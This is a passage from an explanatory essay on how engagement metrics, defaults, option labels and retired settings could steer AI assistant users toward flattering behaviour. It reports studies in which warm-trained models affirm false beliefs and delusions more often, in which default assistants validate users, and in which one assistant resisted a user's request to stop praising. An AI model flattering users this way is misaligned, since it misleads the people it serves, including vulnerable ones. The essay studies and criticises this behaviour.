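| Overall return rate | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Returning users per million | 596,000 | 602,000 |

Flow B's return rate is 0.6 percentage points higher, or 6,000 more people. With a million users in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 points, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a team that goes by return rates will choose flow B. The team can do this without checking which settings people picked. Perhaps a designer moved the supportive option to the top because it made the screen look tidier.

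Flow B put 150,000 more people on the supportive setting to gain those 6,000 returning users, or 25 people for each extra user who returned.

The calculation assumes that the setting causes the difference in return rates. People who pick a supportive assistant may instead be keener on chatting, and would return 62% of the time on any setting. Flow B would then move some less keen users onto the supportive setting without changing how often they returned, and the overall return rate would be 59.6% under both flows. A randomised test of the two flows would reveal this, but a chart of return rates by setting would not. The example also assumes that the setting affects the extra 15% as much as it affects people who chose it under flow A, and that flow B doesn't affect return rates in any other way, such as by being quicker to finish.

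There appears to be no public record of a company running this exact test on a tone setting. But OpenAI used the same kind of measure to judge HH, and a team aiming for 5% more daily users would presumably welcome a gain of this size. Whether unintended steering can be manipulation depends on the definition.

### Why return rates can mislead a well-meaning company

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the measure to the New York Times, saying the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But heavy use isn't always a good sign. When OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people used it more.

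Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company could go wrong even if it only wanted to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more, or may wish that someone would take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl, though refilling a bowl of salad would be safer.

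Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides a person into an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and treats the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's real ones. The person goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. On average, an item is worth v̄ to the forward-looking side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the forward-looking side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item makes the impulsive side carry on automatically. They call p "moreishness".

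The forward-looking side gets something out of the first 1/(1 − q) items, on average. After that, the person stays only on impulse, for another p/(1 − p) items, and loses W on each. For someone who chooses to visit, the expected session length T and net value S are therefore:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The company can observe T but not S. With invented values of v̄ = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results:

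| Content | Session length (items) | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest: q = 5/6, p = 0 | 6 | 6 |
| More moreish: q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish: q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly too moreish: q = 0.8, p just above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because the user quits |

Sessions grow from five items to six whether the company makes the content more rewarding or just harder to put down, so an A/B test based on session length can't distinguish the two changes. If the content becomes even harder to put down, sessions keep getting longer until a visit is no longer worth it and the user stops visiting altogether.

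Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about media platforms, so applying their model to an assistant takes some interpretation. Agreeable replies could be moreish if they keep Mara chatting about her bakery long after the conversation has stopped being useful to her. They wouldn't necessarily be bad for her, because in the model content can become more moreish and more valuable at the same time. For example, a kind reply might get her to open the spreadsheet.

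In this model, return rates measure value to the user better than session length does, because the user's forward-looking side decides whether to visit. People who come back expect the visit to be worth something, but it may be worth much less than it could be. The user in the table keeps coming back even when the net value has fallen from 5 to 1. The model also assumes that people can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them, which is doubtful for flattery because they may struggle to recognise it.

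*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it, and Twitter had found in A/B tests that it increased time on the platform. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

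People rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Engagement can therefore rise while people get hardly any more of what they say they want, and less of it on some subjects. Because platforms test for retention, the researchers had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Pursuing engagement evidently doesn't always produce something pleasant, so it won't necessarily produce flattery.

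Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted. Anger and partisanship fell, but partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore also produce a feed that agrees with them more, and the same could happen with an assistant. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers looked at one moment on a social network, so these gaps may differ in size for chatbots.

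### What pushes the other way

Flattery can also lose a company users and money. HH won its tests, but complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw it within days of its release. A short test on a small group can miss such damage to a product's reputation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. ChatGPT had "deeply convinced" one user that a project would succeed, and the user later felt foolish for trusting it. About 10% of the discussions were positive, including one from a mental health professional who defended the affirming approach. People who discuss sycophancy have already noticed it, so they are probably less easily flattered than most users.

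Lawsuits are another cost. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new complaints within a week in October 2026. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the states' suits challenge how ChatGPT earns users' trust and responds to vulnerable people. In a separate case, covered in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions. These are allegations, and the most serious involve severe harm. They give a company good reason to protect people in crisis, but less reason to worry about an assistant that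 is a bit too encouraging about Mara's bakery.

Professional customers may have more influence over everyday flattery. Sacra estimated that business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in 2026. An employer who pays for help with code or contracts loses money if the assistant approves mistakes, and doesn't personally enjoy the praise. But customers who check answers don't necessarily remove the incentive to flatter. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers toward what the user already believes, even though it gains nothing from agreement itself. If the user checks all answers at the same rate,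 it does best by exaggerating in the other direction. In the model, no pattern of checking makes truthful answers the company's best policy.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and to block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good. It replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model even though this lost it some users' affection, which suggests that it meant at least part of the promise. In its advertising principles of January 2026, OpenAI added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That rules out one measure of engagement, but a company could still optimise for how many people come back, which was the measure behind both HH's advantage and the Code Orange target.

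Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend toward more sycophancy in newer models since 2024, which is evidence against commercial pressure steadily making assistants more flattering. But they gave every model the same standing instructions, so their comparison couldn't detect a company moving more of its users onto a supportive setting without changing the model.

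## Defaults: settings that apply unless the user changes them

The simplest way for a company to put more people on a setting is to make it the default. Mara then has it from her first message without choosing it. If she never changes it, the company can say she was free to do so. How much that freedom matters depends on why people keep defaults and how many do.

### Why people stay with a default

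Changing a setting takes effort. Mara would have to know that ChatGPT has personalities, find the menu, and guess from a few words how Candid would differ from what she has now. This might take two minutes, but it is easy to put off because the effort comes today and the benefit is spread over months of conversations. More likely, she never thinks about changing the setting, in which case keeping the default doesn't mean she rejected the alternatives.

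A default can also look like a recommendation. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, argued that people treat a default as a sign of what policymakers think they should do. If a government registers everyone as an organ donor unless they object, people may conclude that officials think donating is right. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a replication of that work, calls this "an implicit endorsement". Mara might likewise assume that OpenAI knows its product better than she does and has given everyone the version that works best. That inference is sensible if the company chose the default for its users' benefit but wrong if it did so because more people came back the next day, and she can't tell which from the menu.

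Finally, people tend to judge a change against what they already have, and to mind a loss more than they enjoy a similar gain. Mara would lose encouragement she is used to if she switched from an agreeable assistant to a challenging one, and frank assessments if she switched the other way, so she could be inclined to keep whichever she was given. The outcry when GPT-5 replaced the warmer GPT-4o may have been partly a reaction to loss, although many of those users may simply have liked GPT-4o better.

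A company that wanted to reduce its default's influence on users would have to address each of these causes. For example, a shortcut to the personality menu would save Mara some effort, but the default would still look like the recommended option.

### How strong defaults are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted decisions toward it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For a choice between two options, Columbia Business School translates this into a 27% advantage for the preselected one. On a standard conversion, if two options are otherwise equally popular, about 63.3% of people choose an option when it is preselected and about 36.7% when the other one is.

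Most of the studies found that defaults worked, but several found no significant effect and two found the opposite effect. Defaults had stronger effects in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Choosing an assistant's tone is a consumer decision, and users could easily see the default in both ways, so there is some reason to expect a strong effect.

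*The Limits of Defaults* found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. The evidence came from four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilots. Someone hurrying through a first session may therefore rely on the default more than someone who takes time to compare personalities. But comparing personalities requires opening the menu, which most default users may never do.

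There is a dispute over how far to trust averages like these. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them available. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of many kinds of nudge, including reminders, labels and product displays. Its average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, based on 447 effects from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). According to *How Well Do Nudges Work*, a summary of the research, changes to the structure of a decision, such as defaults, worked better than changes to the information people receive. The spread of results suggested that about 15% of nudges might backfire.

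Mertens and colleagues themselves reported "moderate publication bias" toward positive results. Publication bias arises when researchers and journals publish successes but not failures. If forty teams test a useless nudge and only the two that get positive results by chance publish, readers see two successes and no failures. Statisticians can try to correct for this bias by looking for signs of it, such as small studies with suspiciously large effects or many barely significant results.

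Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with such a correction and concluded that "no evidence for the effectiveness of nudges remains". This is a serious objection to the 0.43 figure and a reason to suspect that 0.68 is too high, since researchers who study defaults publish in the same journals and face the same pressure to report a success.

Defaults could still have an effect, because the conclusion is about nudges as a class, and some nudges can have large effects even if the average is near zero. The lack of remaining evidence for an effect also doesn't establish that there is none, and any correction for missing studies depends on assumptions about which ones are missing. Some critics who expect little from nudges in general make an exception for defaults.

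Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to meta-analysis in general and chose the nudge study as a typical example. It argues, among other things, that an average over very different interventions doesn't describe any of them. That applies to 0.68 too, because a preselected pension plan and a preselected chatbot personality have little in common. The figure is good evidence that defaults often matter, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a default on any particular screen.

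### What happened when researchers changed the default search engine

A field experiment on a real product avoids some of these problems. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) studied why so many desktop internet users in the United States use Google.

Researchers required some Google users to choose actively between search engines, which raised the market share of Bing, Microsoft's rival engine, by only 1.1 percentage points. These users had to make a choice anyway, so the small increase suggests that the effort of changing a setting was not the main thing keeping people on Google. The researchers also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Of those who accepted, 33% preferred to continue with it afterwards, having found it better than they expected. For others, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, and many never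 changed it back, which they attribute to persistent inattention.

The experiment separates causes that a meta-analysis tends to combine. People stayed with Google partly because they believed it was better, and some of them changed their minds after using the alternative. People also stayed with Bing after someone else had switched them to it, which a long-standing preference for Bing can't explain.

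Something similar could happen with assistants. Mara can't easily imagine what months with a challenging assistant would be like, so an active choice might only reflect her existing guess. Two weeks of using one might change that guess. Proposals to make every user pick a setting may therefore achieve little, since a forced choice did little in the search experiment.

The comparison with search engines has limits. Poor search results annoy people within minutes, whereas a flattering assistant can be pleasant to use and its faults hard to see, so inattention could last longer with assistants. On the other hand, people may care more about how an assistant talks to them than about which search engine they use, and so notice a change sooner.

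### Where assistants' defaults sit

If users tend to keep the default, it matters whether the ordinary assistant is more inclined to flatter or challenge them. Myra Cheng, who led the research on people in conflict, told HealthDay (*Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?*, 2026) that "by default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong". Conlon and Schwardmann also found that ordinary models side with the user, though much less strongly than the most flattering version the researchers could produce.

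Hall and Hart tested a default in a study published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. They asked whether AI itself makes people think less carefully, or whether people's liking for validation shapes it to do so. According to Lee, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model in its default state.

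People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental engagement. The default chatbot affected liking, enjoyment and engagement in much the same way as the validating one.

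So a user who never changes the settings may already get roughly the experience a validating setting would give. But the study covered only one conversation on one kind of problem, and people can feel they have learned something without learning it. The study also didn't test whether anyone made a better decision.

Two chatbots can also have similar effects on people while giving different answers. Naveed and Fain's accuracy tests showed that a default can be as pleasant as flattery and still be far more reliable. The Hall and Hart result is therefore better evidence of how defaults feel to users than of how often they mislead them.

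Users also learn from a default what to expect. If they discount the flattery they expect, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, flattery distorts their decisions only when there is more of it than they are used to, or when they are naive about it. Quietly making a default more flattering would then do the most damage before users adjusted. New users have had no time to learn what to discount, and they are also the most likely to be on the default.

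A company can change its default without rebuilding the model. Lee reports a simulation by de la Rosa and Madisetti, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Answers that affirmed a delusion fell by 73.8% when the models were told not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user, and by 77% when the models also checked their own replies. No real patients took part, so the result provides little evidence about preventing harm. But it suggests that much of the agreement in a default comes from a decision the company could change with a few sentences of instructions.

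Some users consult AI about decisions like Mara's. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling. Among those 449 people, 17.8%, or about 80, said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on an AI's advice. The survey didn't measure how agreeable the advice was, but if few people change their settings, most of the 80 got it from an assistant on its default settings.

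### How many people change anything

No major company appears to have published how many users change a tone control. The available figures concern related choices, and they are low.

The closest figure for the share of people who picked a preset personality comes from OpenAI's post about goblins, which reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Because this is a share of responses, a few heavy users could account for much of it. It also covers only one of several presets, so the share of people who had picked any preset could have been considerably higher.

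Users' choices of model show a similar pattern. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day. The share among people with access was higher, because only paying customers could choose it by then. Still, few people selected it each day, even though it had inspired one of the loudest protests in ChatGPT's history.

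An earlier change to ChatGPT shows how much the use of a feature can depend on whether the user or the system selects it. Before GPT-5, people generally had to choose one of ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself. Sam Altman wrote in August 2025 that the share of users using reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free tier, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Curiosity about a new model may explain some of the increase, but many of these people had probably been missing out on a useful option, since it is unlikely that so many suddenly had harder questions.

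Counting how many users change a setting would still miss some dissatisfied users, because people have other ways to get around a default. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes ChatGPT users who wrote custom prompts or gave the assistant a persona to make it less flattering. Others compared its answers with a rival's. A company that counted only changes made in the personality menu would record these people as content with the default. Other users may not have noticed the flattery or known what to do about it.

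### The same thousand users under two defaults

To see the effect of a low switching rate, suppose an assistant has two settings, one flattering and one not. Out of 1,000 users, 546 prefer the flattering setting and 454 prefer the other. This split comes from the three-way comparison, in which 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. Assume also that one in ten users who dislike their default switches, since nobody has published the real rate.

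If the flattering setting is the default, the 546 people who like it keep it. About 45 of the others switch away and 409 stay, so about 955 people end up on the flattering setting. If the other setting is the default, only a tenth of the 546 switch, so about 55 people end up on the flattering one.

In general, for N users, of whom a share p prefer the flattering setting and a share s of the dissatisfied switch:

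Flattering default: N[p + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

Other default: Nps

Difference: N(1 − s)

Changing the default moves 900 of the 1,000 users whatever the value of p, the share who like flattery, because the difference depends only on the rate of switching. The table shows how the difference changes with that rate.

| Dissatisfied users who switch | On the flattering setting if it is the default | On the flattering setting if it is not |
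|---|---|---|
| 10% | 955 | 55 |
| 50% | 773 | 273 |
| 73% | 669 | 399 |
| 100% | 546 | 546 |

The 73% row corresponds to the average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, a gap of about 27 percentage points between the two defaults. One in ten is therefore a much more pessimistic assumption than the experiments support. But experiments usually show participants the choice, while an assistant's users may never see the menu, so the real rate for a tone control could plausibly be nearer the top of the table. Even at 73%, the default determines which setting most people end up with.

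The example also assumes the same switching rate for both kinds of dissatisfied user. Users who want encouragement may switch more often because they notice its absence in every reply, while those who want criticism may not notice that the assistant left it out. If 30% of those who want encouragement and 10% of those who want criticism switched, a flattering default would still leave 955 people on the flattering setting, and the other default would leave 164 there instead of 55. More people would then stay with the flattering default than with the other one.

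A company could defend the flattering default by pointing out that, with one in ten switching, it leaves 409 users on a setting they don't prefer, compared with 491 under the other default. That argument is fair if the 54.6% reflects what people want over time, but a vote after three short conversations can't establish that. The argument also has to rest on evidence about preferences gathered separately from the settings themselves. A company that looked only at its own records would see 955 people on the flattering setting and might conclude that almost everyone wanted it, even though only 55 of the same people would have been on it under the other default.

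## Onboarding questions, option labels and missing options

Some users do change their settings. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 1,071 people who had used social AI whether they had personalised an AI companion in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions. Only 213, about 20%, gave a clear yes. All the respondents took surveys for pay, so the share among ordinary users could be quite different. Inertia doesn't explain the settings of people who change them, but a company can still influence their choices because it writes the questions and decides which options to offer.

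### Two questions about the same pair of behaviours

Suppose an assistant can behave in two ways. It can endorse the user's plans and leave out criticism, or it can point out mistakes and weak plans whenever it finds them. A designer could put this choice to new users in either of these forms:

- "Would you like your assistant to be supportive or critical?"
- "Should your assistant tell you what you want to hear, or tell you when you're wrong?"

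Mara gets plenty of criticism from her manager, so she would probably answer "supportive" to the first question. She might well give the opposite answer to the second, since few people like to think they want flattery. The company would record either answer as her choice, even though the only difference was the screen she saw.

Psychologists call this a framing effect. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

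The sign-up questions are a looser case because "supportive" and "tells me what I want to hear" don't mean the same thing. The first describes how the behaviour feels, and the second describes what it leaves out. A user who responds to the wording isn't being irrational, since it is the only information on the screen, but each question gives only one of these descriptions.

Both questions also imply that an assistant can't be kind and honest at once. OpenAI avoids this with its Candid option, which it describes as "direct and encouraging". Someone put off by the word "critical" might pick it. So a company that wants users to consider a challenging option can make it sound appealing without misdescribing it.

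The order of the options can matter too. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied elections in Ohio, where the order of names on the ballot varies between precincts. Order affected the result in about half of the 118 races, nearly always in favour of the candidate listed first, by 2.5% on average. The effect was stronger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, which suggests that people rely on order when they have little other information. A new user comparing two unfamiliar personalities is in a similar position. Randomising the order would stop it from favouring one option overall, but it wouldn't help individual users choose better.

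When the app asks can also affect what a user chooses. On her first day, Mara has no conversations to judge by. If the app asks just after she has described a row with her manager, she will probably want comfort. She may want a stricter assistant if she has just found an error in her budget that it missed. ChatGPT can already offer to change a user's tone preferences in the middle of a conversation, so companies have some control over the timing.

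There seems to be no published experiment on the wording, order or timing of an assistant's sign-up questions, so the size of these effects is unknown. One simple test would be to repeat the comparison of three unlabelled assistants, this time describing them differently to different groups, and measure how much the votes change. The effect at a real sign-up might be larger, because new users read the labels before they have tried anything.

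### When a label names a style but the setting changes the substance

A label can be pleasant and accurate but still leave out part of what the setting does. The option is then a hidden bundle, because a user who picks a style also changes the substance of the answers. The retired Nerdy preset was a mild example. Someone who picked it for the jokes also got OpenAI's instruction to promote critical thinking, which, if anything, favoured challenging the user.

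A warmer assistant may also be more likely to agree with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the comparison of three assistants.) They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to make the replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

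The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increases in its results are smaller, from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine, with an overall estimate of 7.43. The summary's range presumably describes particular models and conditions. Even the average increase is large, since the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task.

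The gap also depended on what else was in the user's message:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate analyses, so the small differences between the last three mean little. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy and agreement from the warm version and a correction from the original.

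The training process itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to about 7 points.

OpenAI tells people who use its warmth and enthusiasm controls that they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". This could be true and still omit what Mara would want to know. The warm models in the experiment did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. But they were wrong more often in conversation, particularly when the user was sad or mistaken.

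Training a model to be warm is different from choosing a preset, which may only add a few sentences of instructions. The researchers therefore also gave the warmth instructions as a system prompt to three models that had not been trained to be warm. Accuracy fell in a similar pattern, but the drops were smaller and less consistent across models and tasks. The largest drops, up to 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the larger Llama, came when the user stated a false belief. So instructions alone can reduce accuracy, although the evidence is weaker than for training. Real products can also combine the two, as OpenAI did when it both trained and instructed its models to play the Nerdy part.

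None of this research tested ChatGPT's own warmth control. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at disagreeing kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers might preserve both warmth and accuracy by training models on warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They also accept that their tests could overstate the risk if people rarely combine personal feelings with factual questions. But Mara might combine them by writing that she is miserable at work and thinks four months' savings will keep a new bakery open through its first year. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how accurate ChatGPT is with warmth set to More, Default and Less.

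If warmth turned out to change only the tone, there would be less to worry about, since tone alone had no significant effect on the judgement of people in conflict. Mara can reasonably ask for kindness, but a label that mentioned only kindness would mislead her if the assistant also agreed with her more.

She would also struggle to tell which setting was responsible for an answer. According to OpenAI, a saved memory can override or weaken a personality's style, and a personality doesn't necessarily affect drafts, code or other content the user requests. Mara might test a preset on an email, see no difference, and conclude that it barely matters, even though it could matter a great deal when she asks about her job.

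### Microsoft's Real Talk

Labels can only help users choose among the options a company offers. In October 2025, Microsoft announced Real Talk, an optional conversation style for its assistant Copilot that "challenges assumptions with care". This came close to a control for disagreement. At first it was available only to signed-in adults in the United States. The name also framed the choice, and unusually it favoured the challenging option, because it implied that ordinary conversation with Copilot was less real.

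Windows Latest, a news site that covers Microsoft, reported a wider release of Real Talk in January 2026. The mode used Copilot's memory of the user, chose a depth and writing style for each conversation, and let the user see its reasoning. When the site's writer asked Copilot how Real Talk worked, Copilot replied that it would "push back when something doesn't make sense". A model's description of itself is poor evidence of how it behaves, but at least one user had a similar impression. Round Cat Rawlins (2026) wrote in *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that the mode exposed logical flaws and questioned its own assumptions, without the patronising tone of ordinary Copilot.

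Microsoft had withdrawn Real Talk by the time Rawlins posted on 4 March. The company told Windows Latest that the mode "was always an experiment" and that it would build what it had learned into Copilot more broadly instead of keeping a separate feature. It said the trial had taught it about people who want "more than simple validation from AI". Rawlins repeated another explanation, that Microsoft had paused the mode to focus on other priorities, but this came second-hand from a volunteer in a Discord chat.

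The public record doesn't show that Microsoft dropped Real Talk because challenging people made them use Copilot less. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many people used the mode or how often they came back, and Windows Latest reported that one of the company's aims for it was to improve engagement. In the October announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that the company was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". His statement deserves only limited weight because it is the company's account of its own motives, but there is no direct evidence against it in this case.

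Microsoft later withdrew Mico, a warm animated character that reacted to users during voice conversations, in much the same way. Mico had arrived in the same October release. In *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, Microsoft explained that Mico had helped it learn about warmth and expressiveness, and that those lessons were shaping Copilot. The character remains only as a tutor. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* (2026) reported the change as Microsoft was merging its consumer Copilot app with its Microsoft 365 one. Simplifying the product seems at least as plausible a motive as avoiding disagreement.

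Building the lessons of Real Talk into ordinary Copilot could do more good than keeping Real Talk as a separate mode, because most people stay on the default. Microsoft had already promised in October that ordinary Copilot would sometimes push back. But outsiders cannot check how much of Real Talk Microsoft kept. Users who want Copilot to challenge them more than it does by default now have to ask for that in their own words.

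### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu even though many people wanted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described the model as known for a "complacent, people-pleasing communication style". GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI took it off the menu at the same time, with what Willison (2025) called "no deprecation period at all".

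After a day of protest, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced that it was available to all paying users, who no longer had to switch on a setting for older models to find it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Altman also pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 29 January 2026 and retired it on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

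People missed more about GPT-4o than its flattery. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the #Keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it, often for work. Others objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that this loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest, but the posts are only evidence that the two occurred together. The sample is also limited to 381 accounts whose owners cared enough to campaign in public.

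Some still did more than a year later. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, covered a proposal that month for OpenAI to release the model's weights so people could run it themselves. On 23 October, OpenAI was due to shut off the oldest version available to developers.

Even while GPT-4o was on the menu, selecting it didn't guarantee that users would get it. Wu notes that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever one the user had selected. Someone who had picked GPT-4o for its warmth could lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it. The name on the menu thus didn't fully describe what the user would get, though there may have been good safety reasons for switching models, given what had happened to some vulnerable users.

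OpenAI justified the retirement partly by pointing to the Friendly style and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm that it had since added. This assumes that a company can move warmth from one model to another separately from the model's other traits. Users of GPT-4o had chosen all its traits together, including its creativity and whatever tendency it had to agree with them, and the Friendly style on a newer model might reproduce only some of them. A model that agreed less would be worse for users who wanted the agreement, but could be better for those who had only wanted a kind tone.

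OpenAI dropped GPT-4o, an agreeable model, even though this angered some of its most devoted users. The engagement argument alone doesn't explain that decision, since it implies that companies will keep agreeable options and drop challenging ones. Other concerns, such as safety, running costs and a simpler menu, can evidently outweigh a style's popularity. But when a company removes an option, users also lose a way to record that they prefer it. If Mara would have picked Real Talk and now uses ordinary Copilot, her settings look the same as those of someone who never wanted to be challenged.

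### People who believe the choice was theirs alone

Custom instructions seem to leave companies less room to steer users, since users describe what they want in their own words. Skjuve and colleagues collected written answers from 169 people in the US and UK who had customised an AI, mostly ChatGPT. The most common aim was more useful practical help, which 83% mentioned. Emotional support or companionship came up in 40% of the answers, and 19% of participants wanted more pushback, often because they found the ordinary assistant too agreeable. One had tried to stop the assistant from praising everything but found it "quite resistant to my instructions".

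Of the users, 55% said that they alone had directed the customisation. Some had kept the AI out because they didn't want its bias to affect the result. Others saw it as a tool with no opinions to consult, or had never thought to ask it. Another 41% had involved it, for example by asking it to improve the wording of their instructions.

Skjuve and colleagues doubt that the line between these groups is as clear as participants believed. About 70% of participants had revised their instructions after seeing how the assistant behaved. Suppose Mara writes, "Be honest with me about my plans." The assistant praises the bakery and adds one small concern about parking. She decides this is about the right amount of honesty and leaves the instruction alone. She never asked the assistant for advice about its settings, but its answer influenced that decision. The researchers use the term "pseudo-autonomy"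 for situations like this, in which users feel in control while the company still decides much of the assistant's behavior.

The survey can't establish how often this happens, because it didn't include conversations or measurements of what the customised assistants did. Trying something and adjusting it is also a sensible way to choose. When Mara tries on shoes, they influence which pair she buys, and we wouldn't usually think the choice is less hers. But an assistant's answers can also affect the judgement she uses to evaluate them, so a flattering assistant can seem objective.

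Asking users whether anyone influenced their choice is therefore an unreliable way to detect steering. Mara could honestly answer no even if she had picked "supportive" on a screen where the only alternative was "critical".

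## Dark patterns in settings menus and in conversation

A default or a flattering label can steer Mara, but she can usually still find the alternative, choose it and keep it. Some designs, called dark patterns, interfere with those steps. A company could bury a control, nag her about it, or switch it back after she changes it. Nobody appears to have measured how dark patterns affect users' choice of tone or challenge settings in an assistant, so the evidence comes from a sham sales offer, cookie banners, social media feeds and companion chatbots.

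### What makes a design a dark pattern

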